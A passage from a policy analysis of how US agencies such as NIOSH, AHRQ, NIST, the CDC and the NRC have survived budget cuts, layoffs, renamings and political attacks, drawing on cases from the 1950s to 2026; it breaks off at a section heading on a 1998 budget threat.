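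Congress can still write other rules into an agency's statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority large enough that the president's party needs at least one vote from the other side. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees. But these rules mostly help opponents block action. A quorum rule can prevent a president's appointees from changing an agency's policy, but it also lets a president stop the agency from acting by firing members and not replacing them. It is therefore poorly suited to an agency whose defenders want it to keep publishing or testing.

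Congress could instead take back some of the powers it gave commissions on the understanding that they would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, expects a president would veto such a law, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass it.

### Law and money without staff

A fired commissioner has a clear claim to bring in court. Layoffs and withheld money have been harder to challenge, even where Congress has authorized and funded the work. The Supreme Court allowed the 2025 layoffs to continue, and that September, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, it let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire within days.

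The Court issued that order because it thought the 1974 law against impoundment probably barred private groups from trying to force the spending through the ordinary route for challenging agency decisions. The law lets the head of GAO sue instead, but GAO belongs to Congress and depends on it for money, and a lawsuit can easily outlast a one-year appropriation. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the president may refuse to spend the money, although for funds about to expire, the delay had much the same effect as letting him refuse.

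Some programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, now have budgets but almost no staff. The Associated Press's *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) found in August that Congress had given the agency's Alzheimer's disease program $41 million for the year, but the program had no staff. The Office on Smoking and Health, with $246 million, had also lost its staff. The administration had laid off the experts in these and several other programs, or put them on paid leave and barred them from working. Democrats in Congress say this is illegal.

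These programs have both the authorization that the Biological Service lacked and the appropriation that OTA lost. Some of the money could in principle still reach states or outside groups, but somebody has to choose the recipients and check the results. As at USAID, the administration avoided the vote that a statute is supposed to require. A new CDC director, Erica Schwartz, took over in August 2026 under pressure from Congress to revive some of the programs.

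### The pandemic office with one official

The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy shows how little a statute can do for a small coordinating body. The bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 required the White House to establish the office to keep federal health and security agencies working from one plan. At its peak in 2024 it had 15 employees, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, though a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that its team had more than 20 experts.

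Six staff members remained when Trump returned to office, and all had left by the end of June 2025. The administration appointed no one to the office, but it did not abolish it or ask Congress to repeal its law. Some news reports named the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker as its director, but Think Global Health reports that he worked at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, and never took the post. He resigned in July, which left both the office and the council without a senior official for pandemics.

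The office's duties were the kind that courts find hardest to enforce. It coordinated other agencies and didn't issue licenses to companies, so no one could easily show that leaving it unstaffed had harmed them. The White House could also argue that it was meeting the need in another way. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together.

Former officials dispute that this works. In 2025 Trump ordered new guidelines on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous and set deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later the White House had not released the guidelines, and one former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. It is hard to know whether a fully staffed office would have met the deadlines, but under Biden the same office helped finish biosecurity policies.

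In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of the office. She was its only employee, on loan from the health department. Because the law was still in force, the White House could restart the office with one appointment. But none of the earlier staff remained, and their outbreak response playbook had gone to the National Security Council when the office emptied. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity.

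## Supporters in both parties

An agency is safer if it has a constituency, meaning people and organizations that use its work and will defend it. When the last staff left the White House pandemic office in 2025, few people outside government lost a service, so few had a reason to complain.

An agency's users protect it when they notice that a cut has taken something specific away from them. They live in states and districts that both parties represent, so neither party can ignore them. They appeal to the legislators who control the agency's money, and those legislators make it easier for the government to reverse the cut than to defend it. The Geological Survey's state and local users supported it this way in 1995.

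Agencies often fail to gain supporters because many of the people who benefit from their research never find out. Someone who didn't take up smoking because of a government campaign can't tell that the campaign worked, which may be one reason the CDC's smoking office still had no staff in August 2026. Other agencies have satisfied users but too few of them, like the Office of Technology Assessment, which served a small number of congressional committees. Some users are afraid to speak. The EPA fired employees who had signed a critical letter, and a company that needs federal contracts or approvals may also fear retaliation if it objects.

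An agency's opponents can have a constituency too, as the National Bureau of Standards discovered in the early 1950s.

### The battery additive affair

The bureau, now called NIST, did a little product testing for federal regulators. In 1952 this cost $25,000, or 0.05% of the bureau's spending, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. One of the products was AD-X2, a powder that California businessman Jess Ritchie sold for reviving worn-out car batteries. It was mostly magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate. The bureau had been warning people about battery additives since 1925.

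Bureau scientists treated old batteries with AD-X2 and with similar mixtures of their own, left some cells untreated for comparison, and found no benefit. The Army got the same result with 200 batteries in the field. The bureau published these findings in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of the year. He asked his distributors to write to their senators. Between July and December, 28 senators and one representative wrote to the bureau about AD-X2. The distributors were effective lobbyists because they were losing money, lived all over the country and could trace their losses to the bureau.

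The bureau's director, Allen Astin, tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result because the bureau had changed a rule about adding water. Astin thought Ritchie had accepted the change.

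Many of Ritchie's customers believed the product worked. The historian Martin (2025) reports that the bureau attributed this belief to the product's instructions, which told people to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly. Those steps can revive a weak battery without any additive.

The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953, with Republicans controlling both chambers of Congress. The new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had been a director of a company that thought AD-X2 had saved one of its batteries. In February the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, ordered Ritchie's mail stopped as fraudulent, but it suspended the order three days later at Weeks's request. On March 24 Craig Sheaffer, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. The following week Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau's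 scientists were not objective enough, because they "discount entirely the play of the market place."

Newspapers reported the firing on March 31. That day a former president of the American Physical Society called the current president, Enrico Fermi, to ask for a response. The society and the Federation of American Scientists soon published protests, and senators from both parties criticized how Weeks had handled the matter. As many as 400 bureau employees threatened to quit. Their threat was serious because the bureau also developed weapons, and the head of its weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile program.

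Weeks also needed scientists' cooperation. He had publicly promised an outside review of the bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to judge its work on batteries. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to do this unless Astin stayed, at least temporarily. Bronk also belonged to the bureau's visiting committee, a group of outside scientists required by law to report to the secretary every year. On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him until the reviews were finished.

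Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August, after he asked the visiting committee to suggest successors and it unanimously recommended keeping Astin. The Academy's committee on batteries called the bureau's testing "excellent" and found AD-X2 "without merit," according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), but it did not report until October 30. Its verdict therefore can't explain the reinstatement, although the people conducting a separate review of the bureau's functions had already been advising Weeks privately. The threat to weapons research and Bronk's refusal probably did more to change his mind than the evidence about batteries.

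Astin's personality also helped. Republican senators questioned him for hours in June and remained unconvinced about AD-X2, but they came to respect him. Martin thinks the outcome might have been different under Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, an outspoken liberal whose opponents had driven him out in 1951. Even the visiting committee had at first considered using the affair to replace Astin with a director it preferred.

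Astin's supporters had skills that the government needed for its missiles and a reputation that Weeks needed for his review, but they had no network of local officials like the Geological Survey's. A threat to resign is much weaker against an administration that wants the staff to leave.

The scientists saved the director's job, but the finding that had caused the trouble was less well protected. The Post Office canceled its fraud order against Ritchie in the same week that Weeks reinstated Astin. The Commerce Department had ordered the bureau to stop distributing its publications on battery additives, and NIST found no sign that the department ever lifted the ban. The military took over the bureau's weapons work, along with 2,000 employees, and the bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. The car owners who had benefited from those tests were not organized.

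### The occupational safety institute in 2025 and 2026

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had supporters with more influence in Congress. Congress created it in 1970, and it is now part of the CDC. It studies workplace hazards, recommends safety standards, approves respirators and screens coal miners for black lung, a deadly disease caused by breathing dust. A separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), writes and enforces most workplace safety rules.

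On April 1, 2025, the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced 10,000 layoffs. By early May, about 85% of the institute's staff had lost their jobs, received notice or left under pressure, according to *National Nurses United v. Kennedy* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped unions sue over the cuts. The layoffs hit mine safety research, black lung screening, the respirator laboratory and the teams that investigate hazards at particular workplaces.

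Coal miners got some of their services back first. About 200 of the employees worked in Morgantown, West Virginia, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator from the state, asked Kennedy to restore the mining and black lung programs there. She chairs the Senate subcommittee that writes the health department's budget. By the end of April she had announced that "select staff" working on coal miner and firefighter safety were returning. But their reinstatement was due to last only until June 2, according to Safety+Health's *NIOSH to temporarily reinstate dozens of employees, senator says*.

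Meanwhile, Harry Wiley, a West Virginia miner with early-stage black lung, had sued after applying to NIOSH for a transfer to a less dusty job and receiving no answer. On May 13 Judge Irene Berger ruled in his favor and ordered the department to restore the whole Respiratory Health Division. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wiley v. Kennedy*, she reasoned that Wiley could sue because he was one of the people the program served. She also found that mining law and its regulations required the department to provide specific services, including medical examinations and a mobile clinic, and that these were discrete duties courts can enforce.

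Kennedy said the next day that he would reverse 328 firings. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the court, because Senator Capito, who was asking for much the same thing as the judge, had announced the return of more than 100 Morgantown employees on the day of the ruling.

Other opponents had broader demands. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the department's layoffs, including those at NIOSH. Unions representing nurses, teachers, miners and autoworkers filed a separate suit with Dentec, a Kansas respirator maker. Dentec needs NIOSH's approval for every combination of mask, filter and cartridge, and it had about 150 approvals, according to National Nurses United's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The Mine Workers and furloughed NIOSH employees also protested in Washington. A former head of OSHA, quoted in People's World's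 *Biden's OSHA chief tells GOP*, later credited leaders from both labor and management with saving the institute.

The budget fight had a similar result. The administration asked Congress to cut the institute from about $363 million to $73 million in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 3 for $363.8 million, according to AIHA's *Senate Committee Recommends Reinstating NIOSH Funding* (2025), so at most three of its Republicans opposed the money. (AIHA represents workplace health specialists and lobbied for the institute.) The House committee proposed less than the Senate but more than the president wanted. The final law, passed in early February 2026, provided $366.8 million.

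A few weeks earlier, on January 13, the health department had revoked all the remaining layoff notices, which covered about 873 positions, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*. The department's spokesman gave no reason, though his statement mentioned support for coal miners and firefighters. The lawsuits and the approaching budget law may have contributed. The administration did not reverse all its health layoffs, however, and the CDC's Alzheimer's and smoking programs were still empty that summer.

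NIOSH is working again, but it isn't secure. In October 2026 it published *Behind the Battery* (2026), a bulletin on lead exposure among battery workers. The bulletin came from its Division of Science Integration, which the unions had listed as closed in July 2025. Some of the employees the department called back had probably retired or found other jobs during the nine-month wait. NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, was also slower to hire than other health agencies, according to a union cited in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

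The administration has again tried to cut NIOSH's budget, requesting $92.2 million for fiscal 2027, and plans to fold the institute into a new CDC center for chemicals and toxins. The institute's prospects in Congress may improve in January 2027, when Democrats are projected to take control of both chambers. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) predicts closer oversight of worker safety programs as a result.

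### Services and research

One objection to relying on a constituency is that supporters rescue the services they use and don't defend the rest of the agency. Events at NIOSH in 2025 fit this objection well. Black lung screening, respirator approval and workplace investigations resumed in the spring. In July, the laboratory that studies how hazards damage health was still closed, and much of the field research had not resumed.

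Users of research also had more trouble in court. Wiley could cite a medical program that the law required and that he needed. When the unions argued that they relied on the institute's studies to protect their members, the government replied that the unions lacked standing, the legal right to sue. Both sides put that case on hold after the January reinstatements.

The administration's budget requests show the same preference for services with well-known users. The 2026 request kept only mining research, a registry of firefighters with cancer, and a registry and tissue bank for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. *NIOSH Core Functions Face Elimination in FY27 Funding Proposal* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the 2027 request fully funded these three again and describes them as the programs that had received the most political support. The 2027 request also included $16 million for protective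 equipment, including respirator approval, which the 2026 request had left out. Neither request funded the institute's national research program or its university training centers.

But Congress's 2026 law funded the whole institute, not just the popular services. It included $32 million for the training centers, and the January reinstatements covered researchers as well as the people who run clinics. Mining research also complicates the objection, because miners and Capito had asked for it from the start and its divisions were still closed in July, so an organized public doesn't guarantee a quick rescue.

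The campaign to save NIOSH probably helped the less visible research by defending the institute as a whole. The unions argued in their complaint that the surviving services could not work properly without the scientists in the closed divisions. Unions also used general research themselves, for example when negotiating with employers over safety, so they had a reason to defend more than one program. The objection is right about which work is most exposed, but supporters can protect that work if they refuse to settle for the return of their own favorite service. They also have to sustain the campaign for a long time. The NIOSH campaign took nine months, and an agency whose researchers are not on paid leave may lose them sooner.

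Saving a service can also leave the underlying problem unsolved. KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung* reports that the government halted rules meant to prevent black lung in the same period that miners got their screening back. Screening finds miners who are already ill and costs their employers little, whereas preventing the disease by limiting dust can be expensive for a mine.

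### When supporters have a stake in the findings

Support from a regulated industry is especially valuable under a pro-business government, but it can affect what an agency is willing to study or say. In March 2026 the Occupational Safety and Health Appropriations Coalition (2026) told Congress that OSHA and NIOSH were "foundational to helping businesses maintain safe workplaces." That is a sensible argument to make to Republican appropriators. But NIOSH also recommends limits on toxic substances, and OSHA can base rules on those recommendations that cost businesses money. An institute that needs employers to defend its budget has a reason to put more effort into the work they like. It could do this by choosing different subjects, without falsifying anything.

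An industry may also want strict testing. Dentec told the court that it relies on NIOSH to protect it from counterfeit respirators. The institute's approval is worth paying for only if buyers trust it, so honest manufacturers would be worse off if the tests became too easy. They have less reason to want strict testing when a finding counts against a whole industry's product. Such a finding can also turn users against an agency, as it did when surgeons campaigned against the federal health research agency.

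Even the appearance of dependence can hurt an agency. Ritchie's scientific adviser claimed that the Bureau of Standards was too close to battery manufacturers to give AD-X2 a fair trial, and senators questioned Astin about the bureau's relations with industry. The bureau could answer with a test in which the scientists taking the measurements did not know which batteries they had treated. The test didn't satisfy Ritchie, but the Academy could check it.

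Supporters who disagree with each other probably protect an agency better than having no industry support. Either an employer or its workers' representatives can ask NIOSH to investigate a workplace, so both have a use for the institute and each can object if it favors the other. The US AI center also has industry support, but much of it comes from the companies whose models it tests.

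## Changing the name and the mission

In the 1990s back surgeons campaigned against the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research because they disliked its advice. The agency stopped giving advice of that kind, and a few years later Congress gave it a new name and a larger budget. This case doesn't show that a new name can protect an agency by itself, because the agency had changed its work first. What a new name can do matters here because governments have since renamed both the American and the British AI bodies.

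People use the word "rebranding" for four changes that cost an agency very different amounts.

| Change | What a hostile government gains | What the staff usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New name only | A visible break with the previous government, at almost no cost | Their jobs, duties and methods |
| Narrower mission | An end to the work it objects to | The rest of the work, sometimes after a budget cut |
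| New patron or justification | Work that serves its own priorities | Their jobs and skills, but less choice of subject |
| Absorption into another body | One agency fewer, and control through the larger body's managers | Some of the jobs and functions, but no separate leadership |

In 2004, GAO changed only its name and went on auditing. Absorption into another agency can also cause fairly little disruption. The National Biological Service kept most of its staff when it became part of the Geological Survey. If a government changes only an agency's name, it probably objected more to whoever founded the agency than to its work, because the work continues.

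Officials often combine these changes, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Between 1996 and 2001 the health research agency narrowed its mission, took a new name and found a new justification. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to merge it into another office.

### The back pain guideline

Congress created the agency in 1989, after researchers found that the treatment patients received varied greatly from one part of the country to another. The agency was supposed to find out which treatments worked and publish guidelines for doctors. It replaced a small research center that had struggled for money. Ginieczki (2010), in *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep’s Clothing?*, explains that congressional staff put "policy" in the new agency's name to show that it would do more than research. They thought research alone would not attract enough support. One lobbyist said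 it was "as difficult to sell as a dead fish wrapped in newspaper." (Ginieczki was the agency's liaison with Congress for many years, and so knew these events well but was not a neutral observer.)

The agency's budget grew from $98 million in 1990 to $159 million in 1995. In those years it paid a team to review the research on low back pain. The team found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine, and found that complications were common. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline, announced in AHCPR's *New Practice Guidelines for Acute Low Back Problems* (1994). The guideline recommended nonprescription painkillers and mild exercise, such as walking or swimming, for most acute back pain.

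Doctors did not have to follow the guideline, but insurers could have used it to justify not paying for surgery. A committee of the North American Spine Society attacked the review's methods and said the agency had wasted taxpayers' money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon in Virginia, founded a lobbying group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, and organized a letter-writing campaign. One of his patients worked for Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican on the House subcommittee that controlled the agency's budget. Bonilla and two other House Republicans then led an effort to end the agency's funding. *AHCPR and the Changing Politics of Health Services Research* (Gray et al., 2003) gives the fullest account of the campaign, and The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes it at length.

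Eye surgeons attacked an agency study of cataract surgery in 1993, but they never tried to close the agency. According to Gray and colleagues, they dropped their attack when the study's data helped them discredit a GAO report that accused them of operating too often. The back surgeons found nothing they could use in the agency's work.

They also had better timing. The agency had supplied data and cost estimates for President Clinton's failed health care plan, and the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 distrusted it for that reason. The House Budget Committee accused it of playing "an advocacy role in the health care debate." More neutral critics, including GAO and the Office of Technology Assessment, questioned how effective the guideline program was. At a hearing, Bonilla told the agency's director that surgeons believed the back pain study was biased, and that such a strong perception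 "may as well be real, whether it is or not."

In the summer of 1995 Representative Sam Johnson, another Texas Republican, proposed eliminating the agency's funding. The House refused but cut the budget to $65 million. Gray and colleagues call this cut "illusory" because two senior Republicans and a senior Democrat had already persuaded the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee to accept the Senate's higher figure in the final bill. Congress therefore gave the agency $125 million for 1996, a cut of 21%. The agency reduced its existing grants and contracts by a quarter.

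The House subcommittee had also urged the agency to reconsider whether it should write guidelines at all, since medical societies and private companies wrote their own. In 1996 the director told the subcommittee that the agency would stop writing them. The subcommittee praised the decision, but many health researchers regretted it.

John Eisenberg, a physician with friends in both parties, took over the agency in 1997. He visited its critics in Congress, including Randall Cunningham, a California Republican who had once tried to cut its budget severely. After their meeting, Cunningham offered to arrange a public event in San Diego where the agency could explain its work. When the subcommittee's chairman, John Porter, asked how many people's lives the research had improved, Eisenberg began requiring researchers to plan how others would use their results.

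In December 1999 Congress passed a law, sponsored by the Republican senator and physician Bill Frist, that renamed the body the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The law dropped "policy" from the name to make clear that the agency did not set health policy. It also ended the agency's duty to support guidelines and added a provision that it "shall not mandate national standards of clinical practice."

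### Whether the new name mattered

Dates help to separate the effect of a new name from that of the bargain behind it. If an agency's funding and votes recover before its name changes, the new name can't have caused the recovery. These are the agency's appropriations, from Ginieczki's list, alongside the main events.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $159.4 million | The agency published the back pain guideline |
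| 1996 | $125.2 million | House Republicans had tried to end its funding |
| 1997 | $143.5 million | It no longer wrote guidelines |
| 1998 | $146.5 million | Eisenberg worked to win over its critics |
| 1999 | $171.0 million | Last full year under the old name |
| 2000 | $203.8 million | The name changed in December 1999 |
| 2001 | $269.8 million | Congress added $50 million for work on medical errors |

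A deal among senior members of Congress saved the agency in its most dangerous year, before it had changed its mission or its name. Its budget rose 15% in the first year after it gave up guidelines. By 1999 the budget was above its 1995 level, although inflation had canceled out the gain. Eisenberg asked for $206 million for fiscal 2000 long before Congress passed the new law, and he got nearly all of it.

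The much larger budget for 2001 had a separate cause. A week before the agency got its new name, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The Senate appropriations subcommittee held a hearing within weeks and later gave the agency $50 million to study the problem, about three-quarters of that year's budget increase. Patient safety gave the agency a new justification that most doctors and both parties could support.

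This evidence suggests that the new name mostly formalized a bargain the agency and its critics had already made. Ginieczki considers even the law's provision on guidelines largely symbolic, because the agency had stopped writing them three years earlier. But the timing can't prove that giving up guidelines caused the recovery, because Congress was raising spending on health research generally in those years and Eisenberg was a better advocate than his predecessor.

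The law was more useful to the agency than the new name. The agency's original authorization had expired in the mid-1990s, which exposed it to the usual objection to funding an unauthorized program. At the hearing on medical errors, the subcommittee's chairman, Arlen Specter, asked whether the agency needed another law before it could do more. Eisenberg said the law Congress had just passed already allowed a more aggressive research program.

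Under the bargain, the agency lost the power to turn its findings into advice for doctors, which was one of the main reasons Congress had created it, but it kept its research. The 1999 law still required it to study which treatments work and what they cost, and to publish summaries of the evidence. In 2009 Congress gave it $300 million to compare treatments, the kind of work that had angered the surgeons.

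The agency also lost some freedom to choose its subjects. The Senate subcommittee gave detailed instructions on how to spend the money for medical errors, and Ginieczki was in touch with its staff almost every day to make sure the agency followed them. Some researchers complained that this took money away from studies they would have designed themselves. But the staff kept their jobs. AHRQ had 282 employees in 2002 and still had roughly 300 in early 2025.

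### A new mission that brought growth and a new program that failed

The National Bureau of Standards changed its name under much friendlier conditions. In 1988 Congress was worried about competition from foreign manufacturers and wanted the bureau to help American companies develop and use new technology. It passed "a sweeping rewrite of the authorization," as the National Academies describe it, and renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to a notice in NIST's *National Engineering Laboratory's 1989 Report to the National Research Council's Board* (1989), the institute "retains all NBS functions." The staff therefore gave up only the old name, and Congress added two programs for industry.

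The institute's spending grew from $167 million in 1994 to $681 million in 1997, according to OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for less government waste. The name had changed in 1988, so it can't explain the timing of the increase. Much of the extra money probably went to the programs for industry, which had their own supporters in Congress and among companies. The 1988 change is evidence that a new mission can attract money when politicians want that mission, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agency can survive a government that wants to close it.

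One of the new programs, the Advanced Technology Program, soon became a target itself. It paid part of the cost of commercial research that private investors considered too risky, and opponents thought the government should not subsidize companies' products. Congress gave the program $79 million for fiscal 2007, but President George W. Bush requested nothing for 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

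Congress responded in 2007 with a law that, in a single section reproduced in NIST's *TIP Statute*, repealed the old program and created the Technology Innovation Program. The new program could support universities, groups of organizations and small or medium-sized businesses, but not large companies acting alone. NIST's *Technology Innovation Program (TIP)* describes its purpose as supporting research in "areas of critical national need," a broader aim than the old program's goal of helping American companies compete.

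The program now had a new name, a narrower set of clients, a new purpose and a new statute. Its first appropriation was $65.2 million, 17.6% less than the old program had received the year before (Schacht, *The Advanced Technology Program*, 2008). Physics Today (2008) reported that the director had only $8 million to invest in new projects, probably because NIST still had to pay for awards it had already made. In December 2010 the program awarded just over $22 million. Congress then left it out of the spending law for fiscal 2012, and NIST began "an orderly shutdown" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The Technology Innovation Program*, 2011).

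The health research agency had given up the activity its opponents objected to most, but the technology program had not, because it still used public money to help develop commercial technology. Excluding large companies answered one complaint about subsidies, but it may also have removed some of the program's most powerful potential defenders. The program's new purpose was so broad that no group depended on it, whereas research on medical errors gave senators a specific problem they wanted solved.

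The health agency also had influential Republican allies, and its budget recovered during years of growing federal revenue. The technology program lost its funding in 2011, when a new Republican majority in the House was looking for cuts. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in outcome came from the bargains. The replacement did keep the technology program going for about four more years, which could have been enough if a friendlier Congress had followed.

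This exchange did not involve NIST's laboratories. By 2020 Congress had eliminated several of the institute's outside funding programs or merged them into other work. But NIST kept its measurement mission and its own authorization and appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020). An agency can grow by adding a popular program without putting its older work at risk, as long as the two have separate budgets and different opponents.

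### The health research agency since 2025

The bargain of the 1990s was with Congress, and it needed defending more than once. In an undated article, *The Future for The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, Frist wrote that the agency he had fought to save in 1995 was "at risk again." It survived, and in the following years its main protection was still the support of the people who wrote its budget.

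In 2025 the threat came from the executive branch. Officials from DOGE, the cost-cutting operation, told the agency's leaders that they didn't know what the agency did and that its budget would fall by 80% to 90%, according to two unnamed sources in KFF Health News' *What's Lost*. On March 28 the administration announced that it would merge the agency with the health department's planning office to form a new Office of Strategy. Layoffs began on April 1. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers that lobbies for the agency, counted about 100 affected employees.

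Congress again sided with the agency, rejecting the merger and providing $345 million for fiscal 2026, only 6.4% less than before (Roll Call, 2026). But the department had already laid off the people who administered the agency's grants, and about $80 million of the previous year's money went back to the Treasury. *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), published by FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, found that the agency released no funds between September 2025 and March 2026. The agency then canceled all its open grant competitions.

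In July 2026 the agency told researchers that it was ending at least 104 grants early. By September the total had passed 150, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency Devoted to the Safety*, found that the agency had spent less than $15 million of its 2026 money on grants and had issued no new ones in over a year. Grants are only part of its budget, so the rest was not necessarily unspent. AJMC (2026) reported that the agency had 74 employees left, about a quarter of the number in early 2025.

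The administration says that much of the agency's research is wasteful or duplicates work at the National Institutes of Health, and that it has "pushed radical gender ideology onto children." A spokesman told Roll Call that the agency's current head wanted its work to match its core mission. House Republicans made a similar complaint about duplication in 1995, but theirs was about the guidelines. This time the administration applied it to much of the agency's research, so the agency had no single program it could offer to give up.

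The agency's remaining work that most resembles writing guidelines has also suffered. The agency provides staff for the US Preventive Services Task Force, an outside panel that recommends screening tests and other preventive care. The panel did not meet for well over a year after March 2025, partly because the department canceled its meetings. The department had reconstituted the panel by September 2026, but the agency has far fewer people to prepare the evidence the panel uses.

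On October 7, 2026, GAO ruled that the health department had broken the 1974 law against impoundment by withholding the agency's 2025 grant money. In *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, GAO rejected the explanation that this was an ordinary delay. Congress had provided the money as a lump sum, so the department could choose which projects to fund but could not withhold the money altogether. The ruling came more than a year after the 2025 fiscal year ended, and a lawsuit over the grants was still undecided.

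AHRQ has kept its statute, its separate status and nearly all its appropriation, but has lost about three-quarters of its staff. Its staff have fared worse than the Biological Service's did when that agency was absorbed, although the Office of Strategy might well have cut just as many AHRQ staff.

The agency still has the support it built after 1995. More than 260 organizations backed its funding in 2026, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Is Being Dismantled and the Consequences Will Reach Every Part*. The administration has asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by a third for fiscal 2027, but in November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a bill that supports the agency (AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026)). If that bill becomes law, the department would still have to hire new grant staff before the agency could spend the money as Congress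 intended.

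## Nuclear regulation in the United States since 1974

A company can't legally run a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so even companies that dislike the NRC need it to exist. The back surgeons who campaigned against the health research agency, by contrast, could operate on patients without its approval. No president or Congress has seriously tried to abolish the NRC since its creation in 1974. The fights have been about how strict it should be. Accidents have usually made it stricter, and between accidents the industry and Congress have pushed for looser rules.

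### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the conflicting jobs of encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1956 the AEC was considering Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit. Its own expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned in an internal report that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard" (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The AEC let construction go ahead anyway. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) adds that the AEC's chairman had agreed to appear at the groundbreaking before the safety review was finished. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

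By the early 1970s, neither the utilities nor the critics of nuclear power trusted the AEC. Utilities complained about delays, because the average wait for a construction permit had grown from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Critics complained about safety. The NRC's official history describes hearings on emergency cooling systems that took 135 days and showed that the AEC's experts disagreed about its standards. The AEC also announced a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine before it had studied the geology properly, and the plan collapsed in 1972 when local objections proved correct.

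James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971, told the nuclear industry not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." But the AEC still had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, and critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Its regulatory staff got little credit for the safety requirements they had often imposed over the industry's protests.

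Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with support from both the agency's critics and President Nixon. Critics wanted a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear technology. Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and its two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). One took over promotion and later became part of the Department of Energy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. Although the law separated the two roles, four of the NRC's first five commissioners had experience at the AEC.

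### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the emergency cooling almost completely, and about half of the core melted. About 144,000 people left the area. Very little radiation escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

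The NRC's reputation suffered badly. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had compiled the information and passed it on. A presidential commission criticized the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" among its officials. Legally separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation had not changed how everyone worked.

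The NRC issued no more operating licenses until February 1980. It set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, opened an office to study data from working plants, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. By 1987 it was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. After pressure from Congress, the NRC also required a plan for evacuating everyone within 10 miles of a plant, which let state governments resist a plant by refusing to help with the planning. New York did this with the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to operate it.

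In 1990 the NRC tried to exempt very small amounts of radioactive material from regulation, saying this would free its staff for more serious risks. Members of the public called for the commissioners' resignation or even prosecution, and the NRC shelved the idea. The next attempt to loosen regulation came through the budget, which attracts less public attention than a proposal about radioactive waste.

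### The 1998 budget threat

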